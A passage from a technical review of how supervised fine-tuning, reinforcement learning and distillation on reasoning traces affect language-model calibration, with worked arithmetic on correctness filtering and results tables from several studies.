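where *z* is a whole response and τ is any function from confidences to numbers between −1 and 1. Their theorem states that the model is perfectly calibrated on a distribution of questions and answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its cross-entropy loss on that distribution.

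For example, suppose that a model gets only 60% of the questions right on which it is 70% confident. Multiplying the probability of every response that gives the most common answer by 0.64, then rescaling the probabilities to total 1, lowers its confidence to 60%. This reduces the part of the loss that depends on which answer the model gives from $-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 = 0.696$ to 0.673. A miscalibrated model can always improve its loss in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues assume, without a full proof, that training finds such improvements whenever they are easy for the model to learn.

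To make the adjustment, a model must be able to estimate its confidence in its answer before it writes the first token, because it has to start shifting probability there. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a long maths problem, whose answer the model works out in the trace. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that pretrained base models are calibrated when they answer directly, and that step-by-step reasoning or reinforcement learning can make them miscalibrated.

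They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 responses per question. The pretrained models were well calibrated on maths and trivia when they answered in a word or a sentence. The instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the pretrained model and a version with SFT on instructions were both better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

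The pretrained models became underconfident on maths when they reasoned step by step. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but often only a modest share of the samples had that answer. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder competition problems. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a GSM8K question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the model also tended to be well calibrated, which supports the proposed mechanism.

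These results support the likelihood argument for direct answers but weaken it for reasoning models. SFT on traces uses the kind of loss the argument requires, but the model usually can't predict its answer in advance, so the theory doesn't guarantee that its agreement confidence will be calibrated. The argument also guarantees calibration only on the training distribution, and filtered traces contain no wrong answers. The opposing view is based on this second limitation.

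Another problem with token-level confidence is that a model tends to copy its answer from the trace with near-certainty, even when the trace is wrong. SFT on traces reinforces this tendency because the answer in the training data almost always matches the trace, so the loss-minimizing probability of that answer given the trace is close to 1.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

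Two studies from 2026 compare the methods directly, and both find SFT much better calibrated. Their SFT data differ in how closely they resemble filtered traces.

In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of models to answer CommonsenseQA questions and another to classify messages from an OpenAI moderation dataset as safe or unsafe, using 500 examples each. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, the group-based algorithm behind R1. They measured confidence as the probability of the single token that gave the decision. They also tested whether the results carried over to OpenBookQA and XSTest, which were not used in training. The table gives the range of ECE over the three model sizes.

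| Test set | Before fine-tuning | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17–0.30 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.15–0.24 |
| OpenBookQA (new data) | 0.07–0.19 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.05–0.12 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.16–0.24 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.11–0.12 |
| XSTest (new data) | 0.15–0.23 | 0.07–0.12 | 0.12–0.20 |

SFT had the lowest ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set, though GRPO was more accurate in eleven. Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's improvement in ECE to its higher accuracy, because its confidences stayed clustered near 1. They do not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether SFT made the models better at ranking their answers or only lowered their confidence.

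Each SFT example consisted of a question and the correct answer token, with no reasoning trace. The SFT models therefore learned a classification task and answered immediately, while the GRPO models could reason first. The comparison therefore varies both the training method and the presence of a trace.

Yaldiz and colleagues' follow-up suggests that the trace matters a great deal. They sampled 64 responses per question, with reasoning, from the models before fine-tuning. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, whether or not the decision was right. They then replaced a model's trace with one from another question that had led to a different decision. The model switched to the new trace's decision in 92% to 100% of cases, usually with confidence still close to 1. The decision token copies the trace's conclusion, and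 SFT on traces would train the same copying step. There is therefore little reason to expect the low ECE of the SFT models to carry over to models distilled from R1, at least for this measure of confidence.

Xie and colleagues studied training closer to the kind at issue. They trained separate versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO, for 1,600 steps each, on the same 35,000 examples. Four of their seven tests were classification tasks, on which they measured the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. The other three were GSM8K, TriviaQA with supporting documents, and TriviaQA without them. For these, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", a variant of P(True).

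| Model | Average accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT raised AUROC on all seven tests, so it did more than scale the confidences down. On TriviaQA without documents, ECE fell from 0.255 to 0.050 and AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908 even though accuracy dropped from 54.2% to 52.5%, so the fall in ECE was not a side effect of higher accuracy. On GSM8K, Xie and colleagues sorted the answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size. Before training, nine of the groups had an average confidence of 1.000, including one with an accuracy of 84%. After SFT, the group averages ranged from 0.736 to 0.973, and accuracy rose with confidence.

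The SFT model's better-spread confidences were useful for deciding when to search. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of TriviaQA questions that triggered a search from 25% to 31% with the starting model, and from 2% to 84% with the SFT model. With the SFT model and a threshold of 0.7, the system got 95% of the possible accuracy gain from searching while searching for only 58% of the questions.

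For GSM8K, the SFT data included filtered traces. Xie and colleagues sampled several traces per question from the starting model and kept the first one with the right answer, which is rejection-sampling fine-tuning with a cap of one trace per question. For TriviaQA, they sampled until an answer matched the reference. But they also added self-evaluation examples, in which the model saw a mixture of its own right and wrong answers and learned to say whether each was correct. These examples train the same probability that the study measures, and they need the wrong answers that a correctness filter discards. On the four classification tasks, the training data were the original labels.

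The model trained with GRPO was given the same self-evaluation tasks, with a reward for each correct judgement, and its AUROC barely changed. The study is therefore good evidence that SFT on right and wrong answers teaches calibrated self-assessment better than a right-or-wrong reward does. Xie and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered traces without the self-evaluation examples, so the improvement on GSM8K can't be attributed to the traces.

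## The view that keeping only correct traces teaches overconfidence

The likelihood argument supports calibration only on the training distribution, and a correctness filter changes that distribution. Critics point out that the filter removes the examples from which a model could learn how often it is wrong. Simple arithmetic shows that removing them can make a calibrated model overconfident. A 2026 experiment that did not use rejection sampling also found that training towards correct solutions can remove doubt from a model's reasoning. The evidence lacks a controlled comparison of how filtered and unfiltered traces affect a model's confidence.

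### How selection raises confidence

Suppose a group of training questions looks alike to a model. The right answer is *a* for 70% of them and *b* for the other 30%, so the model answers *a* with probability 0.7 and *b* with probability 0.3 on every question. It is calibrated, because its probability for each answer matches how often that answer is right.

Now sample one answer per question and keep only the correct ones. A share of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the questions enters the training set with answer *a*, and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 enters with answer *b*. Among the kept examples, the share of *a* is

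$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} = 0.84$$

SFT moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, so its confidence in *a* rises to 0.84. But *a* is still right for only 70% of the questions. The model is now overconfident by 14 percentage points, even though every example it trained on was correct.

The filter also makes the model more accurate. Sampled answers were right 58% of the time before training and are right 64% of the time afterwards, because the model now gives the likelier answer more often. If the developer repeats the procedure with the new model, the share of *a* rises to 93% in the second round and 97% in the third. Confidence approaches 1, as it would under a reward for correct answers.

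The size of the effect depends on how many traces each type of question contributes. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the average number of kept traces per question with answer *a* and answer *b*. Then

$$\text{share of } a = \frac{0.7\,s_a}{0.7\,s_a + 0.3\,s_b}$$

With *k* draws and no cap, $s_a = 0.7k$ and $s_b = 0.3k$, so *k* cancels out and the share stays at 84%. With a cap of one trace per question, $s_a = 1 - 0.3^k$ and $s_b = 1 - 0.7^k$. Both approach 1 as *k* grows, so the share approaches the true 70%.

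| Draws per question | Share of *a*, all correct traces kept | Share of *a*, at most one kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 81% |
| 4 | 84% | 75% |
| 8 | 84% | 71% |
| 16 | 84% | 70% |

The sampling budget and the cap therefore matter as much as the filter. *STaR* sampled one trace per question, so it belongs in the top row, except for the traces it added through rationalization. Xie and colleagues sampled repeatedly but kept one trace per question, which puts their model near the bottom of the right-hand column. Their filter should cause little overconfidence according to the arithmetic, so their model's low calibration error isn't evidence against the selection argument.

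The same formula applies to distillation, with the teacher's success rates in place of the student's. If a strong teacher solves 95% of the *a* questions and 85% of the *b* questions, one draw per question gives a share of 72%. A student that can't tell the questions apart would then be close to calibrated. Selection should therefore be a greater risk for models trained on their own traces than for students of a teacher that rarely fails.

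The illustration also assumes that the model can't learn to distinguish the two types of question. A model that does distinguish them, or that memorizes individual training questions, will not have the same confidence across the whole group. For long traces, the argument concerns the choice between lines of reasoning more than the choice between answers, and nobody knows how closely the arithmetic applies.

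### Hard questions and failed attempts

A filter also changes which questions appear in the training set. If a model solves a question 2% of the time, the chance that ten draws yield no correct trace is $0.98^{10} = 0.82$. For a question it solves half the time, that chance is 0.001. Even 100 draws yield no correct trace for the harder question 13% of the time. If the filter keeps every correct trace, ten draws yield an average of nine for a question the model solves 90% of the time and 0.2 for the one it solves 2% of the time, a ratio of 45 to 1.

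Real training sets contain many questions that a model solves every time or never. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 responses to each question in a training set and found that 61% of the responses came from such questions. A correctness filter discards every trace from the questions the model never solved, and a cap can't restore them.

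In *Hint Tuning* (2026), filtering 1,000 traces down to the 421 that reached the right answer also mostly removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems. As a result, the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. Losing those traces could affect a model's confidence. When Yoon and colleagues cut exploration out of a student model's traces, the student's stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

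Filtering removes failed attempts, including any in which the model correctly reports being stuck. If every training question has an answer, "I don't know" never passes the check, so the training set contains no examples of abstaining. The traces the student sees may express doubt along the way, but they all end in a definite, correct answer.

A developer can restore the hard questions that filtering removes by showing the model the correct answer before it writes a trace, as *STaR* did with rationalization. But a trace written after seeing the answer may express less doubt than one written without it.

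### Traces written with the answer in view

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference. In self-distillation, two copies of one model serve as teacher and student. The teacher gets the question and a correct solution, while the student gets only the question.

They first examined how a solution changes what the model writes. They chose 100 maths problems that DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student solved between one and four times in eight tries. In each response, they counted occurrences of ten words that often signal doubt, such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "perhaps". The last column below shows their average counts divided by the average lengths.

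| Shown with the question | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| A correct solution without its reasoning trace | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| A correct solution with its reasoning trace | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

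When the model could see the full solution, it used 95% fewer doubt words. Most of this drop came from shorter responses, but doubt words also became about two thirds less frequent per token. Asking the model to include as much uncertainty as possible raised the count only from 8.8 to 31.4.

Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the same model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other written with the full solution in view. The table gives accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

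| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Correct responses, unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Correct responses, solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

The unaided responses are close to the data used in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and they did little harm. The damage came from responses that relied on information the student would not have at test time. Both datasets contained only correct responses, so correctness can't explain why one did more harm. The responses differed in length as well as in how much doubt they expressed, averaging about 12,000 tokens in one dataset and 2,000 in the other.

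The main experiments used SDPO, in which the student writes a response and the teacher copy, which is given the solution, assigns its own probabilities to each next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. On about 14,000 varied maths problems, the DeepSeek student's training score fell at first and only partly recovered. Its accuracy on new problems fell by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. Ordinary reinforcement learning with GRPO raised accuracy slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to count expressions of uncertainty and found an average of 21.4 per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO.

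One example is the SDPO model's error on an AIME problem that asks for the number of ways to fill a grid with six digits so that its rows and columns give certain sums. The model worked out that the top row must add up to 8, but left this condition out when it counted the grids. It checked only the example given in the problem, declared all 1,000 of its arrangements valid, and answered 1,000 instead of 45.

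The result was different in narrow domains. Training logs from the original SDPO work show that the method raised chemistry scores faster than GRPO and shortened responses, in a setting where the training and test questions shared the same six problem types. Kim and colleagues reproduced part of this pattern in maths by limiting the number of training problems. With 128 or fewer, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with responses up to eight times shorter. Scores on new problems fell most when the training set was smallest. Not all scores fell, however. After training on the full maths set with its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-8B improved from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023 but slipped from 25% to 23% on AIME 2024.

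Kim and colleagues tested whether losing doubt words was a cause of the decline by penalizing the ten words during GRPO training, even in correct responses. Accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that some expressions of doubt help the model reason.

The evidence about confidence is weaker. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is lower when the model is more certain of its next word, fell from 0.378 to 0.248 in the DeepSeek student after SDPO. Its accuracy fell too, so it may have become overconfident. But in Qwen3-8B with reasoning off, entropy barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.099. GRPO raised entropy in both models, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes a model more certain. Entropy averaged over a whole trace is also a poor measure of confidence in the final answer, and Kim and colleagues do not compare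 confidence with accuracy.

Rejection sampling differs from SDPO in two ways. The model that writes the traces doesn't see the solution, so a trace can keep all its hesitation and still pass the check. SFT also raises the probability of whole traces that passed, while SDPO corrects the student token by token on responses that may be wrong. The study is therefore better evidence of risk from rationalization and other training on hinted traces than from filtering for correctness.

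When the hint leaks into the text of hinted traces, a student trained on them can learn to present a guess as the known answer. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter teacher each patient's case together with the correct diagnosis, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on the resulting traces. The teacher often wrote phrases such as "the ground truth is nemaline myopathy". At test time, the student had no access to the diagnosis but still wrote such a phrase in 34% of cases, and 89% of those phrases named the wrong disease. Accuracy was 2.7% when the phrase was wrong and 20.5% when there was no such phrase. Deleting the phrases from the training traces almost eliminated them from the student's output and raised overall accuracy from 17.2% to 19.6%.

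### Overconfidence without a correctness filter

Models can also become overconfident when they train on their own answers without a correctness filter, so any test of the selection argument has to account for this.

In theory, unfiltered self-training should change nothing on average. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, show this in one line. If a model with probabilities $p_\theta$ trains on exact samples *y* from its own distribution, the expected gradient is

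$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\right] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the illustration above, unfiltered samples would contain 70% *a* and 30% *b*, which the model already matches. A correctness filter removes some terms from the sum, so the total is no longer constant and training changes the model.

Sumit and colleagues then ran the unfiltered loop on Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning switched off. In each of five rounds, the model answered 3,000 trivia questions and they fine-tuned it on its answers. They measured confidence on 600 separate multiple-choice questions. The model was already overconfident, averaging 96% confidence at 57% accuracy, so they corrected this with temperature scaling before tracking drift, which is how far average confidence moved away from accuracy. Positive drift means overconfidence. The results are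 averages of three runs, except the row for the more confident half, which comes from one.

| Training in each round | Drift after five rounds | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All answers, two passes (standard) | +0.049 | 0.704 |
| All answers, one pass | −0.017 | 0.727 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes | −0.003 | 0.721 |
| More confident half of the answers, two passes | +0.046 | 0.725 |
| Half of the answers replaced by reference answers, two passes | −0.190 | 0.720 |

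Overall accuracy hardly changed in the standard loop, but accuracy on the most confident fifth of answers fell from 87% to 80%. Sumit and colleagues attribute the sharpening to two departures from the theory. First, the loop trained twice on each sampled answer, which pulls the model towards that answer instead of towards the model's own distribution. Second, the sampler cut off the least likely tokens, so the answers were less varied than the model's real probabilities would produce. With one pass over exact samples from the model's distribution, the entropy of its answers stayed flat for five rounds.

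These departures are easy to overlook in work on reasoning traces. Singh and colleagues, for example, trained on their traces for three passes. If a model becomes overconfident after training on filtered traces, the cause may be repetition rather than the filter.

The last two rows of the table are more directly relevant to the selection argument. Keeping the more confident half of the answers produced overconfidence, while keeping a random half did not. A correctness filter is somewhat like selecting for confidence, because a reasonably informed model tends to be more confident in its correct answers. This is only weak evidence, though, because it comes from a single run. Training on reference answers made the model underconfident. Those answers are all correct, but they also cover questions the model gets wrong, which a filter on its own answers would remove. So a training set can consist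 largely of correct answers without making the model overconfident.

The experiment used short answers and a multiple-choice test, and it had no correctness filter, so it can't show how large the filter's effect would be. Studies of self-improvement in general report growing overconfidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found it in three common methods, with a large ECE by the end. The selection arithmetic predicts such growth over repeated rounds, but repetition without a filter would also be expected to produce it. The paper also found that recalibrating the model after self-improvement removed most of the error, which suggests that much of the problem is the overall level of confidence.

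### Filtered against unfiltered traces

Several studies have trained models on correct and incorrect traces separately, but they compare accuracy rather than calibration. The most extensive, *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), used Qwen3-4B to write 16 traces for each of 3,000 maths problems, then fine-tuned several models on either the 22,222 correct traces or the 25,778 incorrect ones. On five maths benchmarks, the models trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on correct ones.

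Even on the training problems, training on wrong answers did little to lower the models' accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Base scored about 13% on those problems before training, 34.6% after training on incorrect traces, and 36.4% after training on correct ones. This is a problem for the selection argument, which depends on how often each answer appears in the data. If training on a wrong final answer barely makes a model more likely to give it, then changing the mix of final answers may not change the model's confidence much either. But models with similar accuracy can still differ in confidence, and the two sets of traces also differ in problem difficulty, because more of the incorrect traces come from hard problems.

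Other results point in both directions:

- Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, found that model-written traces with wrong answers could improve reasoning more than correct traces written by humans.
- In *Hint Tuning*, training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, against 43.3% with the 421 correct ones, and 53.3% against 33.3% on another competition, HMMT 2025. The larger set had more than twice as many examples, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the first gap amounts to two problems.
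- *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) reports the opposite. Llama 3.1 8B scored between 70% and 94% on tests of social bias after training on correct traces from a reading-comprehension dataset, and between 11% and 16% after training on incorrect ones. The unfiltered set fell in between.

The disagreement may arise because a wrong answer in a long maths trace can follow from one slip among many sound steps, while a wrong answer about a short passage can come from misreading the whole text. Whatever the reason, the effect of wrong traces on accuracy depends on the task, and their effect on confidence may too.

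Two methods that aim at better confidence make use of wrong answers, though neither tests the filter itself. One is the self-evaluation training of Xie and colleagues. Wang and colleagues developed the other, a fine-tuning stage called CalibSFT, which prepares a model for reinforcement learning that rewards calibration. They rewrite the confidence stated at the end of each sampled response to the target

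$$c^* = 0.5\,q + 0.5\,z$$

where *q* is the share of samples that solved the question and *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a question that the model solves 20% of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.6 and a wrong one gets 0.1. The model learns the stated confidence from all responses, but it learns the reasoning and the answer only from correct ones.

CalibSFT avoids the choice between training a model to imitate mistakes and hiding them from it. Before this training, the three reasoning models that Wang and colleagues tested stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. CalibSFT improved both calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried. This doesn't show that a filter caused the original overconfidence, because the improvement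 could come from the explicit confidence targets, the wrong responses or the balanced mix of confidence levels.

Existing student models provide some evidence against a simple version of the view. On reasoning tasks, Zeng and colleagues found lower ECE in models trained on reasoning traces than in instruction-tuned models. They also found that the area under the precision–recall curve for detecting wrong answers often got worse. That could reflect the predicted harm, but this score also tends to fall whenever a model becomes more accurate, because its chance level equals the share of wrong answers.

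A direct test would fine-tune one starting model on filtered traces and on unfiltered traces from the same source, then compare confidence with accuracy in both cases. No such comparison is known. Without one, researchers cannot separate the filter's effect on confidence from the effect of imitating long reasoning traces. Prime Intellect has published both kept and rejected traces, which could supply the data. A fair comparison would need to match the two sets for number of examples, difficulty and length, and use the same number of training passes. It would also need to vary the cap on traces per question because, if the selection argument is right, overconfidence should shrink when many traces are sampled for a question but at most one is kept.

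## The view that each kind of confidence changes in its own way

The first two views differ on whether training on reasoning traces makes a model better or worse calibrated. A third view is that this question has no single answer, because training changes the points in a trace at which the model's confidence is informative. Its confidence before it starts might stop predicting which problems it can solve, while its confidence partway through an attempt still predicts whether the attempt will fail. The main evidence is the three-stage study by Li and colleagues, which is directly relevant because its SFT model learned from filtered traces.

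### One starting model and three kinds of training

Li and colleagues made three models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using maths problems from the same two collections, DeepScaler and SimpleRL. For the SFT model, they generated long traces with DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and discarded every trace with a wrong answer. For the RL model, they used GRPO with a reward for each right answer.

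The third model came from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a trace and the teacher corrects its next-token probabilities at every position. SDPO, the method that Kim and colleagues studied, is a version of this in which the teacher has seen the solution. Here the teacher sees only the problem and the student's text, and it is the same 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the SFT traces. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student and $\pi_T$ for the teacher, the loss in its usual form is

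$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, w_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $w_{<t}$ is the text before position *t*.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) distinguishes the methods by the states they train on, where a state is the partial text from which a model predicts its next token. SFT trains on states from the teacher's traces, which all lead to right answers after filtering. On-policy distillation trains on states the student reaches itself, including those that follow a mistake. The SFT and on-policy models therefore differ both in who wrote their traces and in whether a filter removed the wrong ones. Li and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered teacher traces, so their study can't isolate the filter's effect.

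### The confidence score

Li and colleagues took their formula from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*. At each position, it uses the *k* most likely next tokens, with *k* = 20:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_j$$

The minus sign makes this look like a measure of surprise, but a higher score means more confidence. When the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, the other 19 get tiny probabilities with large negative logarithms, which push the score up. Three invented cases show how it behaves:

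| Probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| One token at 0.99, the other 19 sharing 0.01 | 7.17 |
| Two tokens at 0.495 each, the other 18 sharing 0.01 | 6.82 |
| All 20 tokens at 0.05 | 3.00 |

An even choice between two tokens scores almost as high as near-certainty, because the score mostly reflects how unlikely the remaining tokens are. The score is also not a probability, so a score of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy. Li and colleagues call their measures calibration too, but the study tests only whether higher scores go with right answers. It can't show whether 70% confidence means 70% accuracy.

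They tested the models on two years of the AIME competition (30 problems each), AMC 2023, and the 500 problems of MATH500.

### Before reasoning

The first test applied the score just after the prompt, before the model wrote its first token. A problem counted as solved if the majority vote over the model's sampled traces was right, and AUROC here measures how well the score separates solved problems from unsolved ones.

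| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.618 | 0.729 | 0.415 | 0.613 | 0.594 |
| SFT | 0.592 | 0.520 | 0.411 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| RL | 0.464 | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.255 | 0.320 |
| On-policy distillation | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.486 | 0.734 | 0.644 |

SFT lowered the average AUROC from 0.594 to 0.526, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But about three quarters of that drop comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025. If a model solves 10 of 30 problems, the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.11, so a difference of 0.2 between two models could be chance. On MATH500, the drop was 0.033, with a standard error of about 0.035. The models also solve different sets of problems, which makes small differences harder to interpret. The table is therefore weak evidence that SFT damaged this signal, though it does show that SFT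 did not improve it.

The effects for the other two models on MATH500 are too large to be noise. The RL model's AUROC of 0.255 means it usually started out more confident on the problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. On-policy distillation raised AUROC to 0.734.

An uninformative score at this position is not surprising after SFT. The first token of a trace is usually an opening word, and SFT trains the model to match the teacher's opening words however hard the problem is. Filtered traces don't record how often the model solves each question, and Finlay and colleagues argue that confidence before reasoning needs this as a separate training target.

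### During reasoning

The second test used the score to abandon traces that seemed to be failing. Li and colleagues averaged the score over a sliding window, about a tenth as long as a typical trace, and stopped a trace when this average fell below a threshold. They set the thresholds for each problem from 32 warm-up traces, then raised them step by step to see how accuracy changed as the model used fewer tokens. The SFT model gave these results:

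| Benchmark | Accuracy with all tokens | Accuracy with 30% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.84% | 26.90% |
| AIME 2025 | 15.14% | 23.68% |
| AMC 2023 | 52.80% | 60.21% |
| MATH500 | 68.54% | 73.17% |

A low score partway through a trace was thus a useful warning. On the two AIME sets, the SFT model gained 8.1 and 8.5 percentage points, compared with 5.7 and 5.0 for the on-policy model and 1.3 and 3.0 for the RL model. On MATH500, however, the on-policy model gained 6.6 points and the SFT model 4.6. The evidence that SFT gives the best stopping signal therefore comes from the AIME problems.

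These figures appear to be the accuracy of individual traces, because the SFT model's majority-vote accuracy on AIME 2024 is much higher, at 33.3%. Early stopping makes a surviving trace more likely to be right, but a single trace still does worse than a vote over all of them.

Other students of R1 show a similar but weaker pattern. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) tested a confidence threshold on two Llama-based students, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using four maths benchmarks and one science benchmark. With at most a fifth of the tokens, the smaller student's accuracy was 20.3% with the threshold and 14.1% with plain truncation, while the larger student's was 29.7% and 23.6%. With up to four fifths of the tokens, truncation gave slightly higher accuracy for both students.

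### After reasoning

In the third test, Li and colleagues scored each completed trace by its average over all tokens. They sampled 256 traces per problem and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among only the most confident 10%, or about 26 traces. They also tried the top 5% and the single most confident trace. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks.

| Model | Majority vote | Top 10% | Top 5% | Most confident trace |
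|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.2% | 46.4% | 45.1% | 42.3% |
| SFT | 59.8% | 54.4% | 53.6% | 47.2% |
| RL | 57.4% | 62.8% | 60.1% | 56.9% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.5% | 53.5% | 52.0% | 53.2% |

The SFT model had the highest majority-vote accuracy, but filtering by confidence lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points and raised the RL model's by the same amount. More than half of each change comes from a single small benchmark. The SFT model fell from 87.5% to 74.5% on AMC 2023, and the RL model rose from 29.3% to 40.7% on AIME 2025.

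The stopping test and the final test use different baselines, so together they don't show that the SFT model's confidence is informative during reasoning but not at the end. The stopping test compares selected traces with individual traces, while the final test compares them with a majority vote, which is much harder to beat. Based on the full-token figures in the stopping test, the SFT model's individual traces were right 38.8% of the time on average. Its most confident trace was right 47.2% of the time. This difference suggests that confidence in a completed trace is still informative after SFT, though some of it may come from traces that never reached an answer.

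The tests also summarize the score differently. One stops a trace after a single bad stretch, while the other averages the score over thousands of tokens, so a bad stretch barely changes it. This could explain part of the difference between stages. The comparison between the SFT and RL models within the final test doesn't have this problem, since both had the same number of votes and used the same score. That comparison is the study's best evidence that the training method changes what confidence is useful for.

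### Whether imitation makes completed traces look alike

Li and colleagues attribute the SFT result to imitation. The SFT loss acts on every token of the teacher's traces, so the model learns where the teacher's next word was predictable. This would keep local dips in confidence meaningful. But the model also learns to write every trace in the teacher's style, whether or not the attempt is succeeding, so right and wrong traces end up with similar average confidence. On AIME 2024, the SFT model's right traces had higher average confidence than its wrong ones through most of their length, but the scores of completed traces overlapped heavily.

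Two other studies support parts of this account. *SRFT* (2025) compared token probabilities before and after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that SFT changed them across the whole response, while RL changed only a small subset. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) includes a case study in which standard SFT raised the probability of most tokens in a demonstrated trace, including those where the model had been uncertain. The paper links this increase to less varied samples.

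If most tokens are near-certain in both right and wrong traces, the informative tokens would also have little effect on an average over all tokens. In Sumit and colleagues' self-training experiment, which used short answers, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of steps before training and at 90% after five rounds.

However, voting raised the SFT model's accuracy from about 39% to 60%, which is possible only if its wrong traces often disagree with one another. So if the traces are alike, they must be alike in their confidence, not their answers.

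On AIME 2024, by contrast, the RL model's right and wrong traces started with almost the same confidence, then separated once the model had chosen an approach. In the on-policy model, right traces had higher confidence early on, but wrong traces had higher confidence later. Li and colleagues used these patterns to choose which part of a trace to average. For the RL model, averaging only the last 40% of each trace raised top-10% accuracy from 62.8% to 63.3%. For the on-policy model, averaging the first 60% raised it from 53.5% to 55.0%, still below the majority vote. For the SFT model, averaging the last 40% raised it only from 54.4% to 54.5%, so uninformative confidence early in the trace wasn't its problem.

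The graphs behind these patterns combine traces from different problems, whereas a vote compares traces from the same problem. This matters because a model may be confident on a hard problem for reasons unrelated to any one attempt. Across problems, the on-policy model was often more confident in its wrong traces than in its right ones, yet its most confident trace on each AIME 2024 problem was right 24.7% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its traces in general. Calculating AUROC within each problem would test the imitation account better.

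### Results from other distilled models

The study tested one 7-billion-parameter starting model, on maths problems only, with one formula for confidence. The model had already been instruction-tuned, which raises token-level ECE in most of the model families examined in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), so a pretrained base model might respond differently to the same traces.

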